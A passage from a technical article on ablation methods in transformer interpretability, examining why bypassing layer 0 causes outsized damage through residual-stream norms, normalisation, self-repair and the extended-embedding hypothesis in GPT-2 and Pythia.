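| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the optimal score was 11.1% of the zero score, 33.0% of the mean score and 17.7% of the resample score. By the argument above, spoofing made up at least 88.9% of its zero score and at least 67% of its mean score.

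Missing constants seem to explain only part of this. Compared with zero ablation, replacing each component's output with its mean lowered the average score by 31%, while using the best constant lowered it by 94%. Most of the spoofing under zero ablation therefore remained under mean ablation. The mean itself seems to have disrupted later layers, as in the example with the squared output.

The counterfactual scores are harder to interpret. For the median component, the optimal score was close to the counterfactual score, but the average optimal score was only about 12% of the average counterfactual score. A few components must therefore have counterfactual scores far above their optimal ones. The MLP in layer 0 could be one of them, because a counterfactual replacement would insert its encodings of the wrong names next to the embeddings of the right ones, but we cannot tell from the averages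 which components are responsible.

### Why these figures give no artefact share for layer 0

The 11.1% figure is a median over 156 components, 144 of which are attention heads. It therefore mostly describes heads, and a single unusual MLP would hardly affect it, so it does not show that 88.9% of the first-layer effect is an artefact.

Li and Janson's tables summarise all 156 components and have no separate row for the layer 0 MLP. The average optimal score is 0.0035, and KL divergence cannot be negative, so no component's optimal score can exceed the total of 156 × 0.0035, or about 0.55. A score near this limit would still be far above the average. There is no similarly useful limit on the MLP's zero score, so the ratio between the two scores could be almost anything.

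Even a low optimal score for that MLP might not hold on ordinary text. The prompts come from a few sentence templates, and Li and Janson fit a separate constant for each position up to the length of the shortest prompt. These constants can supply part of the encoding that the MLP would normally produce for the tokens common at each position. In varied text, almost any token can appear at any position, so each constant would have to replace the MLP's output for tens of thousands of different tokens.

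Results from a second task, Greater-Than, show how much the templates matter. In this task, the model reads a sentence about an event that began in a given year and must supply a later year in which it ended. All the prompts share one template. Li and Janson again kept a small set of connections, selected separately for each method, and ablated the rest.

| Task | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
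| Indirect object identification | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.176 |
| Greater-Than | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.029 |

Resample ablation gave about ten times the optimal loss on the first task but only about twice on the second, Greater-Than. Two prompts from the first task can differ almost everywhere, while two Greater-Than prompts have the same token at most positions. Li and Janson argue that this similarity makes the resampled outputs less likely to conflict with the rest of the model.

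These scores also don't measure the effect of bypassing layer 0, because Li and Janson ablated heads and MLPs individually. Their definition would apply equally to a whole layer, but bypassing layer 0 removes 12 heads and an MLP together, and the joint effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects.

Second, the zero ablations left the first position of every text untouched. That position always holds the same padding token, so it carries no information about the prompt, and Li and Janson treat it as a structural part of the model. A bypass normally affects every position, so it can disturb any constant signal at the first one, such as a massive activation (an extremely large, nearly fixed value in the stream). Li and Janson's zero scores would not include this damage.

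### When zero and mean ablation agree or disagree

The replacement value can change the ranking of components as well as their scores. For example, suppose two heads feed a linear readout, the first with a mean output of 10 and a variance of 0.01, and the second with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. If the score is the mean squared change in the readout, zero ablation gives 100.01 for the first head and 4 for the second. Mean ablation gives 0.01 and 4, which reverses the ranking. A search for the head behind some behaviour could therefore identify different heads depending on the replacement, and the low rank correlation for zero ablation in GPT-2 small suggests that such reversals are a practical concern.

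The small number-sequence model in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* may contain heads of the first kind, since mean ablation of the heads in layer 1 hardly raised its error. The paper counts layers from zero, so this layer, which it calls the first, is the second of three. Mean ablation leaves the constant part of the heads' outputs in place, so this result cannot show whether the model needs that part. Most of the heads in layer 0 attend to the previous item in the sequence, and a constant could not replace information about that item.

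In other experiments, the replacement value hardly matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied circuits, small sets of components that seem responsible for a model's performance on a task. They tested five models of up to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each task, they measured how much accuracy fell after ablating that task's circuit and after ablating each of the other tasks' circuits, first with zeros and then with means.

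Zero and mean ablation gave similar results for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs. The falls in accuracy under the two types of ablation had a correlation of 0.97 across the 180 combinations of model, task and circuit. Li and Subramani also measured how much more accuracy the model lost when they ablated each circuit than when they ablated a random set with the same number of heads and MLPs. As a share of the model's original accuracy, this extra loss averaged 0.56 under zero ablation and 0.59 under mean ablation for circuits found with one method, and 0.11 and 0.14 for circuits found with another. Agreement was somewhat weaker for circuits made of individual MLP neurons, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.80.

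This agreement is good evidence that a conclusion drawn from zero ablation can hold under a different method, but it has limited bearing on layer 0. Li and Subramani removed many components at once and measured accuracy, which has a floor, so two replacements that both break the model will have similar accuracy even if one distorts its probabilities far more. The circuits they studied also lie mostly in later layers. The agreement therefore doesn't conflict with the large differences that Li and Janson found for single components using KL divergence.

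Mean ablation can also do more harm than zero ablation. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) studied three image-recognition networks, the largest with 50 layers. Fixing a unit at its average activation damaged performance more than fixing it at zero, so they used zero in all their ablation experiments.

A likely reason is that these units use the ReLU function, which turns every negative value into zero. Zero is then a normal value for a unit, and often means that the feature it detects is absent from the image. Suppose a unit has the value 0 on 90% of images and 10 on the rest, so that its mean is 1, and a later step checks whether the value is above 0.5. Fixing the unit at zero gives the wrong answer for 10% of images, while fixing it at the mean gives the wrong answer for 90%, because the feature then appears present in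 every image. If the later step were a linear readout with squared loss, the mean would be slightly better, with an average loss of 9 compared with 10, so the result depends on the later step as well as on the unit.

The update from a transformer layer differs in that its entries can be positive or negative, and the layer has no ordinary "off" state in which they are all zero. Morcos and colleagues' result is therefore a weak argument for zero ablation of layer 0, but it does show that the mean is not a safe choice in every network.

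## How residual size, normalisation and later layers change the effect

Two layers can write updates of the same length and still have very different ablation scores, because the effect of removing an update also depends on the residual stream it is added to and on the layers that follow. Layer 0 is an extreme case in both respects, because its update is added to a stream that holds only the embedding, and every other layer comes after it.

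### Why an update counts for more in a small stream

Many recent models use a simplified form of pre-layer normalisation called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction of the mean:

RMSNorm(h) = γ · √d · h / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the norm of the residual stream (its length as a vector), d is its number of entries and γ is the learned scale. Dividing by the norm discards the stream's length, so an update affects the next computation only by changing the stream's direction.

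Suppose a layer adds an output of norm 6 at right angles to a stream of norm 3. The new stream has a norm of √(3² + 6²), or about 6.7, and the cosine between the streams with and without the output is 3/6.7, or 0.45. The output has turned the stream by 63 degrees. In a stream of norm 100, the same output leaves a cosine of 0.998, a turn of about 3 degrees. If r is the norm of the output divided by the norm of the stream, then for any output at right angles

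cosine = 1 / √(1 + r²)

An output parallel to the stream would only lengthen it, and the next normalisation would remove the difference.

Bypassing a layer also strengthens whatever remains in the stream after normalisation. In the small-stream example, the embedding's component is 0.45 times as long as the normalised vector when layer 0 runs, and equal to it in length when layer 0 is bypassed. Layer 1 therefore loses layer 0's output and also receives the embedding at more than twice its usual strength.

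In *Size Doesn't Matter*, Naihin and Stambler (2026) swapped either the directions or the norms of the stream vectors between random pairs of tokens. Swapping directions produced 219 times as much KL divergence as swapping norms at the same layer. Some of that gap is expected, because swapping directions gives one token the content of another. Swapping norms still had some effect, probably because later layers add their updates to the unnormalised stream, and a longer vector changes direction less when the same update is added. This supports the claim that later layers depend mainly on direction, but it doesn't measure how much layer 0 changes the stream's direction.

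### How the stream grows with depth

In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold. This excludes the first position, where the norm grows much faster early in the network. The norm grows even faster in the smallest GPT-2 model than in GPT-2 XL. Such growth is common, but in some models from EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, the norm falls over part of the network.

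The growth rate also gives a rough idea of how large the updates are. An update that points exactly along the stream needs 4.5% of the stream's norm to produce 4.5% growth. If the update is at right angles to the stream, the same growth takes √(1.045² − 1), or about 30%, of the stream's norm, and the stream turns by 17 degrees. The updates in GPT-2 XL grow with depth at about the same rate as the stream, so later layers can keep turning it.

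Later updates would become smaller relative to the residual stream if their norms stayed constant. At the start of training, each attention layer and MLP has about the same expected output norm, because each receives a normalised input. If these outputs are at right angles, the norm of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so the hundredth output is about a tenth as long as the stream. Training can compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but most models use weight decay, which penalises large weights.

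Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, divided the norm of each layer's update by the norm of the residual stream entering that layer. For the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K questions, this ratio was fairly consistent through the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

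This pattern fits the pruning results, in which models tolerated the loss of many deep layers. It fits the first-layer effect less well, because the damage from deleting a single layer usually drops steeply after layer 0. If relative size alone determined the damage, deleting any layer in the first half should do about as much damage as deleting layer 0.

Csordás and colleagues also measured the cosine between each layer's update and the residual stream it is added to. A positive value means the layer strengthens what is already there, and a negative value means it removes some of it. The cosine was near zero for the first layer, mostly positive for the next few, mostly negative for the rest of the first half, and positive again after the middle. They interpret the near-zero value as a sign that the first layer mainly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. But a near-zero value only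 shows that the layer writes in a new direction, which it could also do by re-encoding the current token.

### Dilution of early outputs

Growth of the residual stream also tends to reduce the effect of ablating an early layer, because the layer's output is a fixed vector that becomes a smaller part of the total. Suppose the stream has a norm of 100 at layer 0 and that layer's MLP adds an output of norm 5. If the stream's norm grows by 5% per layer, it reaches about 432 after 30 layers, and the MLP's output falls from 5% of the stream's norm to 1.2%.

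The small-stream example shows the same effect. With layer 0's output included, the stream has a norm of 6.7. Growth of 4.5% per layer for 30 layers would bring it to about 25. Subtracting only layer 0's original output, which has a norm of 6, at that depth would give a cosine of about 0.97, compared with 0.45 just after layer 0. A small early norm can therefore explain why bypassing layer 0 causes a large immediate change, but not, by itself, why the damage lasts.

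One test of how long early outputs remain useful gives each part of a layer only the most recent outputs, up to a limit called the layer horizon. In GPT-2 XL, the loss falls from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons towards its normal value of 3.14 at longer ones, with the steepest fall between horizons of 10 and 25. Late layers thus seem to need little from outputs written much further back, though the evidence is weaker than it looks because a horizon of 25 does not restrict roughly the first 25 layers, about half the model. Limiting the horizon also differs from bypassing layer 0, since the layers just after layer 0 still receive its output and can pass on what they compute from it.

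Information about the current token can last much longer than these calculations might suggest. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) compared the stream in Gemma-2-2B with the model's embedding table on 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles. The stream stayed closer to the current token than to the next one until about layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar shift at other depths.

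Csordás and colleagues found related causal evidence in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing the residual stream at one position with an average stream for that layer. In an arithmetic prompt, every token remained important to the answer until about the middle of the model. Both experiments show that diluting a vector does not necessarily remove the information it carries. They do not show that layer 0's original vector survives, because later layers can rewrite the same information.

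Lys and colleagues also changed the balance between the embedding and layer 0 during training. They trained 12-layer models with about 150 million parameters and multiplied the skip path by a factor α at one chosen layer:

h_l = α · h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

With α below 1 at layer 0, the raw embedding makes up less of the stream and the layer's output makes up more. This consistently improved validation loss, although the gains from such fixed changes were modest. A model can therefore learn to work well with an even larger relative contribution from layer 0. The result does not directly measure the effect of bypassing that layer in a normally trained model.

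### How a missing update changes later layers

The dilution argument treats later updates as fixed, but a bypass changes them too. Csordás and colleagues measured how much in Llama 3.1 70B by running each prompt normally and then again with one layer bypassed. If u is a later layer's normal update and u′ is its update after the bypass, then

relative change = ‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

Bypassing a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the updates of later layers, while bypassing one in the second half changed them much less. Each change was measured as the maximum over all positions and prompts.

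The late layers were still about as important for the model's predictions, as measured by the Euclidean distance between the original and altered probabilities. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers do important but largely independent work. However, the Euclidean distance can't exceed √2 here, so it is a poor measure of how much worse one severe failure is than another.

A second version of the experiment bypassed the layer only up to a random position and measured the effect only at later positions. Any effect there must pass through attention, because the layer still runs normally at the measured positions. Apart from a few layers at the very top, bypassing layers in the second half had hardly any effect, while bypassing layers in the first half had much more. An early bypass can therefore damage a prediction in two ways, by altering the residual stream at the current position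 and by altering what attention brings in from earlier positions.

A third version separates direct use of an update from these accumulated changes. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's update from the input of each later layer in turn, without passing the change on. Only some pairs of layers showed strong effects, and the layers in these pairs were not always close together. A layer can evidently still use a much earlier update after the stream has grown. The experiment used only ten mathematics questions and based its scores on the largest change found, so it is better at locating such connections than at estimating how common they are.

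### A linear approximation of the damage

Abbes and colleagues combine the size of an update and the response of later layers in one formula. To derive it, let h stand for the streams at all positions together, since attention connects them, and let δ be the change that a bypass causes in h. Bypassing layer l gives

δ_l = −f_l(h_(l−1))

The next layer passes this change along its skip path and also produces a different update:

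δ_(l+1) = δ_l + f_(l+1)(h_l + δ_l) − f_(l+1)(h_l)

For a small change, the difference between the two updates is approximately J_(l+1) δ_l. The Jacobian J is a matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of a layer's update changes with each entry of its input. With I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged,

δ_(l+1) ≈ (I + J_(l+1)) δ_l

Repeating this step up to the final layer L, and multiplying by the gradient g of the loss with respect to the final stream, gives

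score_l ≈ − average of g · (I + J_L) … (I + J_(l+1)) f_l(h_(l−1))

Abbes and colleagues print the main formula without the minus sign, although their proof uses a change of −f_l.

Multiplying out the brackets shows why early position can matter. With only two layers after layer 0, the product is

(I + J_2)(I + J_1) f_0 = f_0 + J_1 f_0 + J_2 f_0 + J_2 J_1 f_0

The first term is layer 0's output itself, which reaches the end along the skip path. The next two are the separate responses of layers 1 and 2, and the last is layer 2's response to the change in layer 1. In a 12-layer model, layer 0 has 2¹¹ (2,048) such terms, while the last layer has one.

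Having more terms doesn't guarantee more damage, because they can point in different directions and cancel. If each Jacobian were simply the number 0.1, eleven later layers would multiply the original change by 1.1¹¹, or about 2.9. If each were −0.1, they would shrink it to about 0.31 of its original size. Abbes and colleagues also note that the product can amplify, suppress, rotate or cancel a change. They still expect a bias towards early layers, because early outputs pass through more layers and help build the streams those layers operate on.

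Normalisation affects the Jacobians in this formula. Its derivative is proportional to 1/‖h‖, so when the norm of the residual stream doubles, a later layer responds half as strongly to a given change, unless its outputs have also doubled in size. In GPT-2 XL, layer outputs grow at about the same rate as the stream, so the Jacobians don't necessarily shrink with depth.

The approximation is least reliable when the missing output is large, because its error grows roughly with the square of that output's size. The small-stream example shows this at the first normalisation, taken here as scaling each stream to length 1. If the embedding is (3, 0) and layer 0's output is (0, 6), bypassing the layer moves the normalised stream from (0.45, 0.89) to (1, 0). That is a change of length 1.05, but the linear formula predicts only 0.40. If the embedding is (100, 0) instead, the actual and predicted changes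 are both about 0.06. So if layer 0 writes an output larger than the embedding, the formula may be badly wrong for the layer whose score needs explaining.

Abbes and colleagues also derive a minimum for the share of the total ablation score that falls in the early half of a transformer:

early share ≥ κ / (κ + L(1 + β)^L)

Here L is the number of layers after layer 0, β is an upper limit on the size of their Jacobians, and κ is roughly the ratio of layer 0's output norm to the largest output norm among the later layers. With L = 11, κ = 10 and β = 0.1, the minimum is 24%. With β = 0.5 it falls to about 1%, so the guarantee is very weak when later layers can respond strongly.

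The theorem's assumptions are also questionable. In GPT-2 XL, updates become longer with depth, so layer 0 may not have the largest output. Abbes and colleagues support their assumption about output sizes by noting that layer 0 accounts for about 62% of the ablation score in transformers, but that score measures damage, not output norm. They also assume in their proof that layer 0's direct term doesn't vanish, and wrongly infer from this that the indirect terms can't cancel it. The 62% figure is still informative, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

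### Transformers compared with Mamba

The same study compared transformers with Mamba models, state-space models that use a running summary of the text instead of attention. For each model, Abbes and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between bypass loss and weight change during fine-tuning. A correlation of −1 means that the two orders are exactly reversed.

The correlation was negative in the smaller transformers but close to zero in the two largest, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. It was positive in the four original Mamba models. In three related models it was +0.54 (RWKV), +0.05 (Zamba2, a hybrid with some attention) and −0.02 (Falcon-Mamba-7B). Model family therefore seems to matter, but the correlation does not cleanly separate transformers from the alternatives.

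Layer 0 also accounted for a much larger share of the total ablation score in transformers than in Mamba models. Mamba models have a skip path too, and their first layer also has the most layers after it, so an early position in a residual network is not enough to produce such a concentrated score. In a Mamba model with 790 million parameters, bypassing layers near either end still did more harm than bypassing those in the middle.

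Abbes and colleagues attribute the difference to Mamba's selective gates, which they say give every layer direct access to the current token. This explanation is doubtful because a Mamba layer computes its gates from the stream it receives, and a transformer layer also has access to the stream at the current position. They also argue that one layer's effect on another fades with distance because Mamba's running summary is stable, but that summary carries information between tokens, not between layers. They propose a better test, which uses a transformer that receives the embedding again at every layer. If layer 0's privileged access to the input causes the pattern, that model should not need to show it.

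Abbes and colleagues recalculated the negative correlation without layer 0. It moved towards zero but stayed negative in every transformer up to 14 billion parameters, and the Mamba results barely changed, so layer 0 alone does not explain the reversed order.

This control doesn't test whether the layer 0 score is an artefact. A rank correlation doesn't measure how far layer 0 is ahead of the next layer, so it would be the same if layer 0's score were twice or a thousand times as high. Leaving layer 0 out also doesn't separate the causes that a bypass score combines.

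### Direct and total effects

An ablation score counts every consequence of removing a component. *The Hydra Effect* divides those consequences according to the route by which they reach the output. In this 2023 study, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues use three quantities:

- The total effect is the change in the output when a component's output is replaced and all later components respond.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output, so the replacement reaches the end only along the skip path.
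- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its original output but the others take the values they would have had after the replacement.

The direct effect is easy to calculate if the scale of the final normalisation also stays fixed. Replacing an output a with a′ then changes the logits, the model's scores before softmax, by

direct effect = W · (a′ − a) / σ

where σ is the original scale of the final normalisation, and W combines its learned weights with the output matrix. The calculation measures how much the component pushes straight towards or away from a next token. It misses anything that the component writes for later layers to use.

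McGrath and colleagues tested a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each attention part and MLP, they replaced the output at the final position with outputs from 15 other prompts. They then measured the logit of the token that was most likely before the replacement.

McGrath and colleagues found that ablations in early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In very late layers, the direct effect accounted for nearly all of the total effect because few components remained to respond. The early-layer result suggests that layer 0 affects the output mainly by preparing inputs for later layers. It also undermines the bound in Abbes and colleagues' theorem, which requires layer 0 to have a substantial direct term. However, McGrath and colleagues left earlier positions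 untouched, so their scores for early layers don't include the damage that would reach the final position through attention if the layer were fully bypassed.

### Self-repair and breakage

In the middle layers, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was often smaller than the direct effect. Removing an attention layer's output caused a later attention layer to contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. In some examples, ablating layer 18 made layer 20 raise the correct answer's logit more. Late MLPs, which normally lowered the logit of the most likely token, also compensated by lowering it less when an attention layer no longer raised it.

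Together, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers where they were strongest. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response, so the response was highly predictable, though this figure doesn't measure how much of the damage it repaired. The model was trained without dropout, so it can't have learned these responses by coping with randomly missing components.

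Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the experiment to individual attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B they resampled each head's output over one million tokens from the Pile, and they ran similar tests on other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B. For the logit of the correct next token, they define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

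Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed positive self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token, sometimes exceeding the direct effect that ablation removed.

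Some of this repair required no response from another head or MLP. Let S be the scale of the final normalisation before the ablation and S′ its scale afterwards. For a head in the last layer of a parallel model, where nothing except normalisation follows,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so S′ is less than S and normalisation scales up everything that remains. If the original logit is 15, ablation removes a direct contribution of 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the new logit is (15 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit falls by only 0.21 because rescaling offsets more than half of the loss.

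For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of tested tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers, normalisation restored about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme ratios from dominating the average.

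A negative self-repair value can mean that later components make the damage worse. If removing an early output takes away a direct contribution of only 0.1 but lowers the correct logit by 3, self-repair is −3 − (−0.1), or −2.9. Rushing and Nanda call this "downstream breakage" when the original direct effect was positive, but they don't investigate it. The term also describes McGrath and colleagues' results for early layers, where ablations with almost no direct effect still caused large total effects.

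Either deletion or spoofing can cause breakage after an early ablation, but the breakage helps explain why backup components may offer little protection against losing layer 0. A later head can replace a missing push towards the right answer only if it still receives the information it needs to find that answer. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that self-repair doesn't seem to occur for previous-token heads, perhaps because models need them on every prompt.

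Rescaling after an ablation can have opposite effects early and late in the model. By the final normalisation, the residual stream already contains most of the prediction, so enlarging what remains tends to preserve the answer. When layer 0 is ablated, rescaling enlarges the raw embedding just before layer 1 uses it.

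## The first layer as a continuation of the embedding

Bypassing layer 0 gives layer 1 the raw embedding, so the damage depends on what layer 0 normally does to that embedding. Researchers often describe the first layer as close to the embedding. This can mean that the model has not yet copied much information about a token to other positions, or that the residual stream at a token's position still resembles that token's embedding vector. Neither kind of closeness shows what layer 0 computes, and either can make an experiment look more informative than it is.

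### Patching before layer 0 changes the token

Before layer 0 runs, all the information about a token is in the residual stream at that token's own position. Each attention layer then copies some of it to later positions. Overwriting the stream at one position before layer 0 therefore removes all the information about that token, but overwriting it just before layer 20 leaves any copies that the 20 earlier layers made at other positions, and the model may still use them.

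One common experiment therefore has a guaranteed result. In GPT-2, as *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) sets out, the stream that enters layer 0 at position i is the embedding of the token w plus a position vector:

h_(−1) = e_w + p_i

Activation patching can overwrite this with the stream from a second text that has a different token, w′, at the same position. The new value is e_w′ + p_i, which is exactly what the model would have computed if its input had contained w′ in the first place. Every later step then runs as it would on the edited text, so

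patching the stream before layer 0 = replacing w with w′ in the text

For example, if we patch the residual stream for "Italy" into the text "The capital of France is" at the position of "France", the model will make the same prediction as for "The capital of Italy is". This would be true even if layer 0 had random weights. The size of the effect depends on how much the word matters to the prediction, and does not measure layer 0's computation.

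Just after layer 0, the equality is no longer exact, because attention may have copied something about "France" to the later positions. The drop in the patching effect across layer 0 is therefore more informative than the large effect itself, because it indicates how much the prediction can draw on those copies.

A bypass, by contrast, leaves the embedding in the stream, where attention in later layers can still copy it, so the lack of copies can't explain the bypass damage on its own. It does mean that no earlier layer has written a re-encoded version of the token that could replace layer 0's.

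### Large early effects in a Mamba model and in fact editing

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, tested a 48-layer Mamba model on indirect object identification, using prompts with three names. They replaced the input to one layer at one position at a time with the same layer's input from a prompt with different names, changing only the copy entering the layer and not the residual stream. At layer 0, the original embedding still continues along the skip path, so this intervention differs from changing the word, and a large effect was not guaranteed.

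Layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects, both in this test and when each layer's output was set to zero. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then tested whether the model needed these layers to move information between tokens. A Mamba layer does this with its running summary and with a short convolution, which combines each token with the three before it. They gave the convolutions in all layers data from a different prompt, then restored one layer at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved accuracy, until accuracy reached about 90%.

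Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers, but layer 0 was missing from 82% of them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that in most cases layer 0 processes each token separately. The model seems to depend on layer 0 for this task, but usually not for mixing tokens. However, all the names in the prompts were single tokens, so layer 0 had no split names to assemble. The method also leaves intact any mixing that is the same for both prompts, and a layer can mix tokens yet be absent from a set if the model can do the task without that mixing.

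A 2026 study of unlearning shows how large early effects can mislead in practice. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, remove facts from a language model by editing the weights of selected MLPs. To choose the layers, they used causal tracing, which first corrupts the words that name the subject of a fact, so that the model becomes less likely to give the right answer. It then restores the original output of one MLP and measures how much of the answer's probability returns:

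indirect effect = probability after restoring − probability while corrupted

They averaged this over 1,000 prompts. At the last token of the subject, the effect often peaked in early layers, but editing those layers significantly harmed the models' general abilities. They therefore edited middle layers in Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2, where the effect at the last token of the prompt was greatest.

The early peaks may have little to do with where the model stores facts. Corrupting the subject damages the model's information about which words it has read, and restoring an early MLP's output puts some of that information back. The answer can then recover even if the MLP holds no facts about the subject. Editing such an MLP would also change how the model encodes the same words in every other text, which would account for the wider harm. Lin and colleagues do not test this explanation or report figures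 for the failed edits. Their result is also not specific to layer 0, since the strong effects in Llama 3.2 extend over roughly layers 0 to 10.

### When the stream resembles the embedding

The cosine between the stream and an embedding is the usual measure of how similar they are, but it fails when all the embeddings share a large constant part.

GPT-Neo 125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, is an extreme case of token embeddings sharing a large common component. The average cosine between the embeddings of two different tokens is 0.93, but it falls to 0.0024 when the average embedding is subtracted from every vector. The high cosine therefore comes from the shared component and isn't evidence that the model barely distinguishes between words.

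The lengths of the vectors explain the change. Write each embedding as

e_w = m + d_w

where m is the average embedding and d_w is the part specific to token w. The embeddings have an average norm of about 11.4, and m has a norm of about 11. The specific part therefore has a norm of only about √(11.4² − 11²), or 3. When two tokens have unrelated specific parts, their cosine is about

11² / 11.4² = 0.93

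which matches the measured value. The average absolute cosine after the subtraction is 0.18, well above the 0.03 or so expected for random directions in a space of 768 dimensions, so real similarities between tokens remain once the offset is gone.

An offset like this can make the stream appear to preserve information about the token that it has lost. If layer 0 erased d_w and left only m, the stream would still have a cosine of about 11/11.4, or 0.96, with the token's original embedding, and about the same cosine with every other token's embedding.

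The offset can also make a large change look small. An update of norm 3 at right angles to a GPT-Neo embedding turns it by only 15 degrees, although the update is as long as the token-specific part of the embedding. This layer would get a low score on measures of how far a layer turns the stream, such as Block Influence. It is safer to subtract the average from both vectors and check whether the stream is closer to its own token's embedding than to other tokens' embeddings.

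GPT-Neo is unusual, but a milder form of the problem can occur in other models. In GPT-2 small, the average cosine similarity between embeddings is about 0.23, which also implies a shared part. Layer normalisation does not remove this part, because it subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, not the average vector over all tokens.

### The extended-embedding hypothesis

Neel Nanda proposed, with medium confidence, a version of the extended-embedding hypothesis for GPT-2, the idea that layer 0 mainly re-encodes each token for later layers. In his view, attention in layer 0 does little, and MLP 0 supplies most of the information about which token is at each position. He noted that ablating MLP 0 destroys the model's performance while ablating other MLPs does not, and that tasks that should depend on a token's identity depend heavily on MLP 0.

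Nanda had not checked whether this was true of all sizes of GPT-2. *First Attentions Last* reports that two larger GPT-2 models perform much worse without their first attention layer, so his low estimate of attention's importance may not apply to them.

Lad and colleagues, who hold a similar view, add that deleting the first layer leaves the rest of the network blind to the immediate context and gives it off-distribution inputs. These are separate explanations, and we can't distinguish them by deleting the layer. "Blind" is also too strong, since attention in layer 1 can still access the preceding tokens, though only as raw embeddings.

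*Copy Suppression* offers some better evidence that one later part of the model, an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, recognises tokens by what layer 0 writes. The head lowers the probability of a word that earlier layers predict if the word has already appeared in the text. To do this, it must find the earlier occurrence by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to.

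For the key side, the study used each token's effective embedding, its term for the output of MLP 0 when attention cannot bring in other tokens. For the query side, it used each token's vector in the output matrix, which represents a prediction of that token. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, the query matched the same token's effective embedding most strongly. On prompts about who receives an object, MLP 0 was also the largest key-side source of the head's preference for one name over another. A head ten layers later can therefore identify tokens from MLP 0's output. This doesn't show that every later component uses that output, or that the raw embedding wouldn't work in its place.

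### A first MLP that a table can replace

In Pythia, one part of the hypothesis is true by construction. Pythia adds no position vector to the embedding. It uses rotary position encoding, which rotates the query and key vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on their position. The stream entering layer 0 is therefore just e_w. Pythia's layers are also parallel, so MLP 0 reads this stream without any contribution from attention. Its output is

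M(LN(e_w))

and this is the same vector every time token w appears, whatever text surrounds it. Someone could run MLP 0 once for each token in the vocabulary, store the results in a table and delete the MLP. Apart from rounding, the model's predictions would not change.

*Transformer tricks* (Graef, 2024) uses the same fact to speed up models. Its table stores the queries, keys and values (the vectors that attention mixes) before rotation, together with the sum of the embedding and the MLP's output. For Pythia-6.9B, the table replaces about 184.5 million weights, and the model reads 16,384 stored numbers per token instead. The table is larger than those weights, so the model's total size grows by 6%. The speedup is at most about 3%, because the method applies to only one of 32 layers.

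The stored sum makes the idea of an extended embedding literal. Define

e′_w = e_w + M(LN(e_w))

The stream after layer 0 is then e′_w plus the attention output. Pythia is mathematically equivalent to a model that has no MLP in its first layer but has two embedding tables. Attention in layer 0 reads e_w, and all later layers receive e′_w along the skip path.

Setting MLP 0 to zero is the same as giving those later layers the wrong table. The damage could be enormous because the later layers were trained with e′_w, but it would not be evidence of contextual computation.

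There are two possible reasons why training doesn't put e′_w directly into the embedding table. Attention in layer 0 may work better with a different vector from the one later layers need, and without MLP 0 a single table would have to serve both. MLP 0 also applies the same weights to all tokens, so it may help with rare tokens, whose entries in the embedding table receive little training.

The argument covers only MLP 0. Attention in layer 0 still mixes tokens, and its output enters the stream alongside e′_w, so MLP 1 does depend on context. Lad and colleagues deleted Pythia's first layer whole, which means that their result combines the loss of the table with the loss of attention. How far the argument applies to other models depends on the order of the two parts and on how the model encodes position:

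| Model | Order within a layer | Position | What depends only on the current token in layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Parallel | Rotary | Queries, keys and values before rotation, and the MLP output |
| Llama 2, Mistral | Sequential | Rotary | Queries, keys and values before rotation |
| GPT-2 | Sequential | Added vector | Only the embedding itself |

### Why GPT-2 is different

In GPT-2, MLP 0 receives the position vector and the attention output as well as the embedding. With A for the attention output at position i, it computes

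M(LN(e_w + p_i + A))

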